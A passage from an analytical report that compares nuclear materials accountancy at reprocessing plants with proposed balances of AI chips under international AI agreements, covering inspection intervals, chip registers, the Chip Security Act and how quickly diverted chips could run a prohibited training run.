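The loss at Thorp is only partly comparable to theft, because nobody was trying to hide it and it left traces in the sump, the temperature and the tank volumes. A thief would have removed the solution from the cell and perhaps adjusted the records.

### What the critics say

Much of the published criticism goes back to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that campaigned against the civil use of plutonium. Miller argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. But according to Lyman, Miller calculated that weekly inventories would make it possible to detect the abrupt diversion of 8 kg at a large plant, and he listed weekly NRTA among the improvements that might change his conclusion.

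Lyman doubts that operators can do this in practice. A proper physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the clean-out, so weekly balances depend on less certain measurements of the plutonium still in process. Kuperman and colleagues at the University of Texas report a 6% uncertainty for the Rokkasho system that measures plutonium in the area where solution becomes powder. They also cite Johnson's 2006 statement that Rokkasho could not come close to the goal of detecting 8 kg, even with an overall uncertainty of 0.7–0.8%.

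Frequent balances are weakest at detecting slow losses. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it had received according to reactor records. The shortfall averaged about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how Japan could know these figures so precisely. There is no evidence of diversion, but the discrepancy grew to this size despite monthly balances. Part of it again arose from the comparison with reactor records.

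BNFL had claimed much more for the method. Jones, in *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, called it vastly superior to conventional accountancy and said it gave much greater control of protracted losses, biases and systematic errors. The simulations support this if the operator knows that its instruments are stable and that nothing went missing during an initial period. BNFL could reasonably assume that nothing had gone missing from its own plant, but an inspector who suspects the operator cannot. The claim is therefore stronger for a company managing its own plant than for international safeguards.

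The critics' other main concern is that inspectors depend on the operator. At Rokkasho, inspectors share the sampling system with the operator and the laboratory with the Japanese authorities. Lyman sees a risk of tampering, as do Kuperman and colleagues. They also note that the team behind the Rokkasho safeguards credited its success above all to full cooperation from the state and the operator. An inspectorate could not count on such cooperation in a country that was trying to build a bomb.

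Before Thorp opened, Foulkes wrote that statistical methods had advanced a great deal but verification had received less attention. He said a designer could provide the means of checking the data, but how much assurance inspectors gained would depend on how they used them. Another early paper, *IAEA verification of materials accounting in commercial reprocessing plants*, predicted that larger plants with NRTA would need faster verification and perhaps inspectors continuously present.

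Laboratories at the plants have since cut much of the delay. Euratom's laboratory at Sellafield could give results within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*. At Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson judge the on-site results to be as good as those from the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. A separate tracking system follows the inspectors' sample bottles from the laboratory to the sampling point and back, and confirms that the sample came from the right tank. Inspectors are supposed to withhold their readings until the operator has declared its figures, so that the operator cannot adjust them to match.

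These are good answers on speed and on tampering with individual samples, but they don't change the size of the measurement errors, and the IAEA's staff did not claim that they did. The agency and its critics largely agree on what accountancy can detect at a large plant, but disagree on whether cameras, tank readings and short-notice visits compensate for what it can't detect. Nobody has a detection probability for those measures.

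### Choosing an interval from process data

Sandia National Laboratories has worked on a way to close balances every day, or even every hour, with the instruments that operators already use to run a plant. Precise laboratory measurements make very short intervals impractical, but flow meters and level gauges produce readings all the time. The method that Cipiti and colleagues propose works as follows:

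1. For each tank or other unit, the computer calculates a balance of the total volume or mass of solution. The best of these instruments have errors of about 0.1%.
2. Instruments on the pipes shine light through the solution to estimate its plutonium concentration, with an error of 1–2%. This is to catch a thief who replaces the stolen solution with an equal volume of something else.
3. Computer models estimate the contents of columns and evaporators, probably to no better than 3–5%. Cipiti and colleagues consider this adequate because these units contain much less plutonium than the tanks.
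4. A statistical test looks for a loss in each series of balances.
5. When laboratory results arrive, the analyst can use them to correct the earlier balances.

Cipiti and colleagues use Page's test, whose running score S is:

**S<sub>i</sub> = max(S<sub>i−1</sub> + MUF<sub>i</sub> − k, 0)**

Here k is an allowance subtracted from every balance, and the test gives an alarm when the score S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose k is 1 kg and h is 5 kg. Starting from a score of zero, a single MUF of 7 kg raises the score to 6 kg and causes an alarm. If every MUF is 2 kg, the score rises by 1 kg each time and passes the threshold at the sixth balance. A steady loss of 0.9 kg per balance would never cause an alarm by itself, because it is smaller than the allowance.

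The analyst therefore has to set the test to suit the balance interval. Theft of 1 kg a day adds 10 kg to a ten-day balance but only about 0.04 kg to an hourly one, so k has to be much smaller for hourly balances. Cipiti and colleagues simulate the plant without any theft and adjust k and h until the false alarm rate is acceptable. Their data would allow almost any interval, but they say false alarms are an important constraint on the choice.

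A plant that operated 200 days a year and closed balances every four hours on each of 20 tanks would produce 24,000 results a year. To average only one false alarm a year, no more than about one result in 24,000 could be a false alarm. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face frequent false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. The staff at Thorp had learned to ignore the sump gauge in this way.

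The simulated results are promising. Cipiti's 2011 study simulated the removal of 8 kg of plutonium from a tank just upstream of the accountancy tank, close to where the pipe at Thorp had broken. With volume balances every four hours, the test gave an alarm before half of the plutonium had gone, whether the removal took 24 hours or 1,600. The 2015 study simulated a thief replacing plutonium solution with uranium solution over 1,000 hours. Daily plutonium balances detected the substitution after about 250 hours, when roughly a quarter of the material would have gone.

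Thorp's control system already recorded the volumes leaving the previous tank and arriving in the accountancy tank. Burrows and colleagues report that the difference between the two grew, but that operators did not routinely look at these records. The difference would have been noticeable only once the leak was large, but an automatic comparison might still have given a warning soon after 15 January, about two months before the accounts did.

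Such a comparison finds missing liquid, not missing plutonium. A balance of plutonium at the front end would need a much better measurement of the spent fuel. Cipiti calculated the longest period over which someone could spread a theft of 8 kg there and still be detected:

| Random and systematic error of the spent fuel measurement | Longest theft detected |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 4 hours |
| 5% | About 8 hours |
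| 1% | About 320 hours |
| 0.5% | About 640 hours |

The front end of a large plant may contain 150 kg of plutonium, so a 5% error in the stock is 7.5 kg. Closing the balance every hour cannot remove that error. Even if measurements were accurate to 0.5%, a thief who spread the removal over more than about four weeks would escape detection.

The good results for slow thefts elsewhere in the plant also need some caution. At a plant the size of Rokkasho, running 200 days a year, about 1,000 kg of plutonium would pass through in 600 hours. A systematic error of 0.2% in the input measurement alone would come to 2 kg. By then, a thief taking 8 kg over 1,200 hours would have removed 4 kg. Cipiti's version of Page's test corrects for such biases, but in the front-end simulations the theft began only after 300 hours, so the test had a theft-free period as a baseline. As in the Karlsruhe simulations,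 a thief active from the start might be much harder to detect.

Sandia developed the method for domestic safeguards, in which the operator protects its own material from theft. Cipiti and colleagues acknowledge that process data can be difficult for international inspectors to authenticate. They would also keep the yearly clean-out and some form of interim balance. Even if the method works as well as the simulations suggest, the daily balance would supplement the less frequent ones at Rokkasho.

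## What would a balance of AI chips count, and how often do proposals want it closed?

Each AI chip has a serial number, so the accuracy of a chip balance would depend less on measurement than on whether the records are true and how soon they arrive. People who propose international agreements on AI have written a good deal about which chips to count, but very little about how often to count them.

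### The chip balance equation

For one country and one period, the balance would be:

**missing chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − closing stock**

This is the ordinary material balance. Production and imports count as receipts, while exports and scrapped chips count as shipments. For a single data centre, deliveries replace production and imports, and removals replace exports.

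Suppose a country starts a quarter with 100,000 AI chips, makes 20,000, imports 30,000, exports 15,000 and scraps 4,000. According to the records, 131,000 should remain. If inspectors find 130,950, 50 are missing.

The balance has no separate term for failed chips, because a broken chip is still in the country. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), broken, defective and surplus chips would count as working until an international body certifies their destruction. Without such a rule, an operator could report 1,000 working chips as failed, deduct them from the stock and use them elsewhere. But the rule means storing failed chips until someone can witness their destruction. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they last four years, about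 a quarter of a steady stock would go through this process every year.

| Term | Who holds the record | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Data centre operators | Within 120 days for the first register in MIRI's draft |
| Production | Chip factories, packaging and assembly firms | Immediately, in MIRI's draft |
| Imports | Buyers, warehouses, carriers and customs authorities | On arrival, but much of it stays in company files |
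| Exports | Exporters and, in the United States, the government | Before shipment |
| Scrapped chips | Data centre operators | When the international body certifies destruction, in MIRI's draft |
| Closing stock | Data centre operators | Every 90 days in MIRI's draft; every six months for some data centres under US rules |

### Where the records come from

The opening stock is hardest to establish for the first balance. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in an earlier MIRI review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that millions of relevant chips already existed and that they knew of no central tracking of them. The later draft treaty gives each government 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find and list its chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. It covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning any cluster with more computing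 speed than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The first register would therefore probably omit some small clusters. Later balances would not reveal them, because a hidden chip is missing from both the opening and the closing stock and the two omissions cancel out. The unmeasured 30 kg of plutonium in the equipment of the Karlsruhe reference plant cancelled out in the same way.

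The limit of 16 also separates registered chips from unregistered ones within each country. Two servers with eight H100s each can stay off the register, but adding a third in the same building would mean all three had to be registered. If an owner sells chips from a registered cluster to someone with only a few, the balance has to treat the sale as an export, even if the chips stay in the country. The draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters to avoid registration. But it requires governments to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor small holders' sales and detect new clusters, so nobody would routinely count the chips in small holdings.

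Production should be easier to follow because so few companies are involved. According to the same notes on the book's website, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. Most AI chips use versions of a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Scher and colleagues want to track new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster, but they leave the methods to an annex that others would have to write. A factory would also have to account for the pieces of silicon that fail testing and never become finished chips.

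The factory's figures could be false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests fitting instruments to the chip-making machines, watching what materials the factory buys, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would also use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits, to estimate the most chips it could make. Such an estimate can expose gross under-reporting but not a small diversion. If a factory could make a million chips a year and reports 900,000, the difference may be due to idle machines.

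A production figure can also be correct when the recorded customer is false. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If each front company had declared its purchases, a balance would have shown these chips as properly made and sold. No one would have discovered the deception until someone looked for the chips at the buyers' premises.

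Export records arrive earliest, because a US exporter has to file shipment details electronically before the chips leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, can see the filing. It shows where the exporter intends to send the chips, but not where they are a month later. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, while others buy from server makers or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Many of these resellers are small, and they are spread around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that following every chip through this network would not be feasible. BIS would often need access to foreign companies' files, and the documents can be forged.

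Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs data for a surge in deliveries that a region's known data centres cannot account for. This might reveal a large undeclared facility, but a few hundred chips would not stand out in a normal month's trade. Under a stronger rule in MIRI's draft, governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even within one country, and wait for the international body's approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer. Except in emergencies, the body would know about every lawful movement two weeks in advance, and any chip moved without an entry would be suspicious.

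Someone has to inspect the chips to establish the closing stock. Existing US records are a poor basis for this because they add up past shipments and do not show the current stock. Suppose a foreign data centre received 5,000 chips over three years, lawfully moved 700 to another site and scrapped 300. The export records would still show 5,000, so an inspector who found 4,000 could not tell from them whether anyone had diverted the other 1,000.

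### What serial numbers change

Unlike a shortfall of plutonium, a shortfall of 50 chips gives the inspector a list of 50 serial numbers. The inspector can ask the operator when each chip arrived and who last worked on it, and if one turns up abroad years later, can use its number to trace it to the place it left. Comparing lists also reveals substitutions that a comparison of totals would miss. If 50 unregistered chips have replaced 50 registered ones, the totals still match, but the lists differ by 100 serial numbers.

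Many discrepancies will come from wrong entries. A technician may mistype a number, or send a chip for repair without updating the register. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, an inspector checking 131,000 chips starts with about 130 discrepancies, more than twice the 50 chips missing in the example. Staff can investigate each of these separately, which is impossible with the random errors in a plutonium balance. The investigations still take time, and an operator with careless records could hide a theft among the mistakes.

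Fakes are a more serious problem. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced them for an inspection. An inspector who read only the labels would have closed the balance with no servers missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends checking that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels.

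A secret cryptographic key inside the chip would be harder to copy than a sticker. Scher and Thiergart note that some AI chips, including the H100, already have one, though it was unclear how well the key was protected. Anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass for the original.

The serial-number check cannot detect undeclared chips, because it covers only chips entered in the register. Baker would have inspectors look for undeclared chips inside declared data centres too, by counting the chips in the server rooms and examining rooms that supposedly contain none.

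### The intervals in the proposals

An operator can update a register from a desk, but closing a balance requires someone to check the actual chips. The proposals give more detail about updating registers than about checking chips.

Scher and colleagues give the clearest interval, requiring each government to send the international body an updated register "no later than every 90 days". The register lists the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of the chips in every cluster above the limit. They explain at length in their notes why they chose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but not why they chose 90 days. If someone removed chips the day after an update, the next register would not be due for almost three months, and a dishonest operator would still list the chips on it.

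The article on registers also provides for on-site inspections and inventory checks, but doesn't say how often they should happen. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Elsewhere the report envisages continuous physical access to the chips at first, mainly to verify what they are doing. Inspectors with this access could close a balance at any time, so 90 days is best read as the longest permitted gap between a government's reports.

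In Scher and Thiergart's review, each sale would trigger an update to the register with the new owner and location. For honest owners, this would be more current than a quarterly report, but a thief would not register the sale. Inspectors would check a random sample of the registered chips, though the review's chapter on locating chips doesn't set an interval for these checks. The review says data centres may need cameras and controls at the perimeter if routine inspections might be too infrequent to catch someone moving chips and using them. On that reasoning, the right interval would depend on how fast a diverter could start using the chips.

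Baker's Appendix G would oblige governments to "regularly update" an international organisation on the location, specifications and identifiers of their chips, without defining "regularly". Inspections would often come at short notice and at random times. Baker adds that governments could require data centres and storage sites to keep chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator could not always claim to have just shipped the ones an inspector asked to see. The appendix does not specify this period, but it would make sense to match it to the inspections. If chips had to stay for at least 30 days and inspectors came at least every 30 days, every chip would be present for at least one visit.

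A rough cost estimate in Baker's next appendix implies a yearly interval. It assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, out of a world stock of 2.5 billion. For a 90% chance of detecting such a violation, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Those figures follow from Baker's formula if inspectors complete one round of checks a year. Monthly rounds would require 12 times as many examinations. Baker describes the arithmetic as extremely rough and the scheme as an illustration of what is possible, not a recommendation.

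The same appendix indicates how often inspectors could visit. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, when estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. At that rate, an AI inspectorate could visit each data centre about every four months if there were 1,000, or about every 13 days if there were 100. Balances could be closed that often only if one visit were enough to close each one, which is doubtful for a building with tens of thousands of chips unless inspectors check only a sample.

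Wasil and colleagues describe periodic inspections, inspectors permanently on site, and visits at short notice when there are grounds for suspicion. In the first two cases, inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, but Wasil and colleagues do not say in the main text how often. They cite the precedent of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If inspectors had the same quota and 100 data centres to visit, they would reach each one about every five and a half years on average. New START is therefore a useful precedent for getting rival governments to accept inspectors, but not for closing balances frequently.

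In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on what the chips are doing. They want to verify that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Their summary sets no interval for counting chips, but it limits the problem to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

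The other report, by Harack and colleagues, is one of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. They record that it relies on inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on and off the chips. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and five include cameras. The comparison classifies the proposals by mechanism and does not cover how often anyone would use each mechanism.

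| Proposal | What it counts | Register updates | Physical checks | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips and the machines that make them | "Regularly" | No interval set; one round a year in the cost estimate | Governments report; international inspectors check |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips, their owners and locations | At each sale | No interval set; cameras if inspections are too infrequent | Owners register; international inspectors check |
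| Wasil and colleagues | Chip identifiers at declared data centres | No interval set | Periodic, continuous or on suspicion | National or international inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Every 90 days, plus 14 days' notice of transfers | No interval set in the article on registers | Governments report; an international body and other governments check |
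| Baker and colleagues | Mainly the use of thousands of chips | None in the summary | None in the summary | Monitoring devices, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |

### What US law requires in 2026

US export rules already produce some of the entries for a chip balance. Licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but the general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. The exception is operators with Data Center Validated End User status, who must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. This is the closest the current rules come to a regular chip balance, although the interval is twice as long as in MIRI's draft and a report is not a physical check. BIS can inspect sites, but its budget is small relative to the number of chips abroad.

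The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would add to these duties by requiring exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" so that the authorities could tell whether someone had diverted them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from that July, listed several ways to comply, including "periodic" audits or inventories at the buyer's site, "periodic" certificates that all the chips were accounted for, and electronic location checks. It did not specify an interval for either of the periodic measures.

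The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 still uses the word "periodic". In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the word does not require random or short-notice visits. An operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the bill at length. The objection is sound, but the bill may not lead to any audits, because the Department of Commerce could choose another mechanism, such as location checks.

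The deadlines in the committee's version run from the day the bill becomes law:

- Within one year, Commerce must require a security mechanism for exported chips.
- Also within one year, it must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.
- Within two years, it must assess whether stronger mechanisms are appropriate, and it then has up to two more years to require them.

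If the bill became law in December 2026, the first two duties would have to be in place by December 2027, and the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about the end of 2030. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first two duties. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. A U.S. House of Representatives (2025) amendment drafted in August 2025 already allowed one year for location verification.

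Rehman also points to a clause that would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. That record would come close to a national chip register, but Commerce would not have to keep it. It would also omit chips that never leave the United States, which other governments would want in an international balance.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that several sources expected it to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that on 13 November it was still one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December.

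The industry disputes whether the requirements can be met. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could implement the mandates. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

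## How soon could diverted AI chips be put to use?

Someone who diverts AI chips has to move them, find a building with enough power and cooling, install and connect them, and then run the computation that the agreement forbids. Together these steps make up the chip conversion time, the counterpart of the one to three weeks that the IAEA allows for turning plutonium nitrate into weapon components:

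**chip conversion time = moving + preparing a site + installing and networking + computing**

With 1,000 diverted H100s, completing a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would take about a month in total if the chips stay where they are. It would take roughly two to five months if they go to a data centre that is ready for them, and at least five months if someone has to prepare the building first.

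### Moving and installing the chips

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that a determined Chinese effort could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. At 10,000 a year, a smuggler would collect 1,000 chips in about five weeks, but a single shipment can be much quicker. Chips are small and valuable enough to send by air, so the calculations below assume one week for a direct shipment and four weeks for one that passes through companies in other countries. Inspectors may have no chance to intercept a shipment. In the Super Micro case, the servers had allegedly reached China before anyone inspected the replicas.

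Preparing a site takes longest if the diverter has to build one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the construction of large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company announcements. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), these sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. The fastest of the five gigawatt-scale sites due in 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming for 12 months. The true times may be somewhat longer, because Epoch AI records the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each milestone.

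A thief would need far less than a gigawatt to run diverted chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server, the network and the cooling, so 1,000 chips need about 1.4 megawatts and 10,000 need about 14. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes power as a constraint on where companies can build gigawatt-scale sites, but many factories and ordinary data centres already have a supply of a few megawatts.

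xAI's first Colossus cluster is a better guide to how quickly someone can convert an existing building. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, the company took over a dormant industrial building in Memphis. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's announcement that 100,000 H100s had come online there after 122 days "from start to finish". xAI then doubled the cluster in about 92 more days. It had plenty of money, and Nvidia helped with the construction. A covert builder would have to do without that help and avoid attention, but would need only about 1% as many chips.

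Installation can be a small part of the time between diversion and use. According to Nvidia's announcement about Colossus, which TechPowerUp reprinted, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 92-day expansion, including any building work, averaged about 1,100 chips a day. At that rate, installing 1,000 chips would take a day, but a small team without the manufacturer's engineers would be much slower. For a ready building, 19 days is a plausible low estimate and 92 days is a cautious high one.

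### The length of the training run

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. It never sustains that rate, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If it achieves 40%, its daily output is:

**10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations**

Dividing the size of a training run by the number of chips and by this daily output gives its length:

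| Size of run (operations) | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days |

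The shortest times are theoretical, since it is hard to divide a small run efficiently among tens of thousands of chips.

The runs would be shorter under Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, and every time in the table would fall by a factor of 2.5. The 10<sup>24</sup> run on 1,000 chips would take 12 days instead of 29. The draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so using them doesn't let anyone train a larger model within the limits, but it does let a violator finish sooner.

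Developers of the largest models generally train them on thousands of chips for several months, the scale that Baker and colleagues studied. IFP, another Washington think tank, notes that developers have historically been able to make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but that they will soon reach the limits of this approach. This problem arises because developers are trying to train ever larger models, so a violator who only wants to exceed a fixed limit doesn't have it.

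### A significant quantity of chips

For chips, the equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity would be the number that could complete a prohibited training run within a stated time. With 30 days as that time, the figures for the draft treaty's three limits are:

| Rule in the draft treaty | Limit (operations) | H100s needed at 40%, 16-bit | H100s needed at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requires approval and monitoring | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 | 4 |
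| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10<sup>23</sup> | 100 | 40 |
| Ban on training a new model | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 | 400 |

A significant quantity for training a new model is therefore about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

Unlike a bomb, which needs a minimum amount of plutonium, a computing run has no minimum number of chips. Half as many chips take twice as long, so 500 would finish the same run in 58 days. The significant quantity therefore means little without a stated time. If inspectors could be sure of noticing a diversion only after 90 days of computing, the significant quantity would fall to about 320.

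Diverting the chips in small portions also works. If a smuggler receives 100 H100s a month and puts each one to work as it arrives, the cluster's total output grows with the square of the time. It reaches 10<sup>24</sup> operations after about 132 days, when the cluster has only 440 chips. Few chips would fail in that time. CNAS estimates that about 5% of AI chips in heavy use fail each year, so a cluster of 1,000 would lose about four in a month.

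The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unregistered clusters is much lower than the significant quantity for either ban. With the 40% assumption, 16 chips would reach the monitoring limit in 18 days, the limit on further training in six months, and the limit on new models in five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the monitoring limit and two years for the limit on new models. They regard small unregistered clusters as an acceptable risk because a prohibited run on one would take so long.

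The quantity for further training, 100 H100s, matters more than it might seem to, because anyone with a copy of a trained model can skip the most expensive stage. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, according to Scher and colleagues, and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Later training can make a large difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index. The scores do not show how much computing the later training took, so they do not settle whether 10<sup>23</sup> operations would be enough to produce a dangerous model.

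In 2023, CNAS proposed inspections designed to detect the smuggling of a much larger quantity, 10,000 chips, within six months, reasoning that a large AI cluster needs many thousands. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 60 times the draft treaty's limit. CNAS wanted to stop China from keeping pace with American developers, whereas the treaty is meant to stop everyone at a fixed level, which requires inspectors to notice much smaller losses.

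### Faster chips and better algorithms

Inspectors can allow for faster chips fairly easily by counting in H100-equivalents. CNAS estimated that computing speed per dollar doubles every two years. If a new chip is four times as fast as an H100, 250 of them make up a significant quantity. With each generation, fewer chips can go missing before the loss amounts to a significant quantity. A single GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia sells as one server, already exceeds the draft treaty's limit for an unregistered cluster.

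Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because they allow the same chips to train a more capable model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this effect by placing 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted the equation:

**C = k ln F + b**

C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the benefit from more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues found k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama, since each family shares one training method, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

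That estimate is very uncertain. Each family has only four models, and the individual families give annual factors of 5, 4 and 20. The full range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues found a higher central figure of 9 when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. Scher and colleagues had used an older estimate of 3.

It is also doubtful whether the gains apply equally to small clusters. Ho and colleagues assumed they do, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, and some make small runs worse. If so, a sixfold yearly improvement overstates what a thief with a few hundred chips would gain.

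In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital. He was responding to OpenAI's publication of similar data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses which measurements developers could use to limit the pace of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that relying on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for regulating large developers, which 10,000 H100s could perform in 29 days.

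A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 H100s the same time. The next table shows how many H100s could produce an equally capable model in 29 days in later years, for three of the estimated rates of improvement:

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
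| 3 | 3,700 | 460 | 140 |

At the sixfold rate, the number falls to 1,000 after about two and a half years, in mid-2029. A training run at the draft treaty's limit could then produce a model that matches a leading one from 2026. The treaty would restrict research on better algorithms to prevent this. If the restrictions failed, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the training limits or the cluster limit for 30 days. The change would last longer only if the United States and China agreed to keep it.

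The disclosure alarmed some supporters of such agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most plans that rely on monitoring chips. One of these, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that covert projects now looked easier, so a pause under Plan A could not last as long.

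Vladimir Nesov, a third participant, was less worried. He noted that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and thought the largest ones had probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He estimated that matching one of them would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations even with the newest algorithms. He also guessed that Anthropic had trained some of its smaller models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take almost four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that a thief with 1,000 chips was far from being able to train a frontier model in 2026.

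Rapid algorithmic progress also makes very slow runs pointless, because someone who waits can start with better algorithms and overtake an earlier run on the same number of chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the diverter can obtain them, the best length for a run is 1/ln 6 years, or about 6.7 months. In that time, about 140 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A diverter with fewer chips would reach the same capability sooner by delaying the start. If the research restrictions worked, the diverter would have less reason to wait, and longer runs on fewer chips would make sense.

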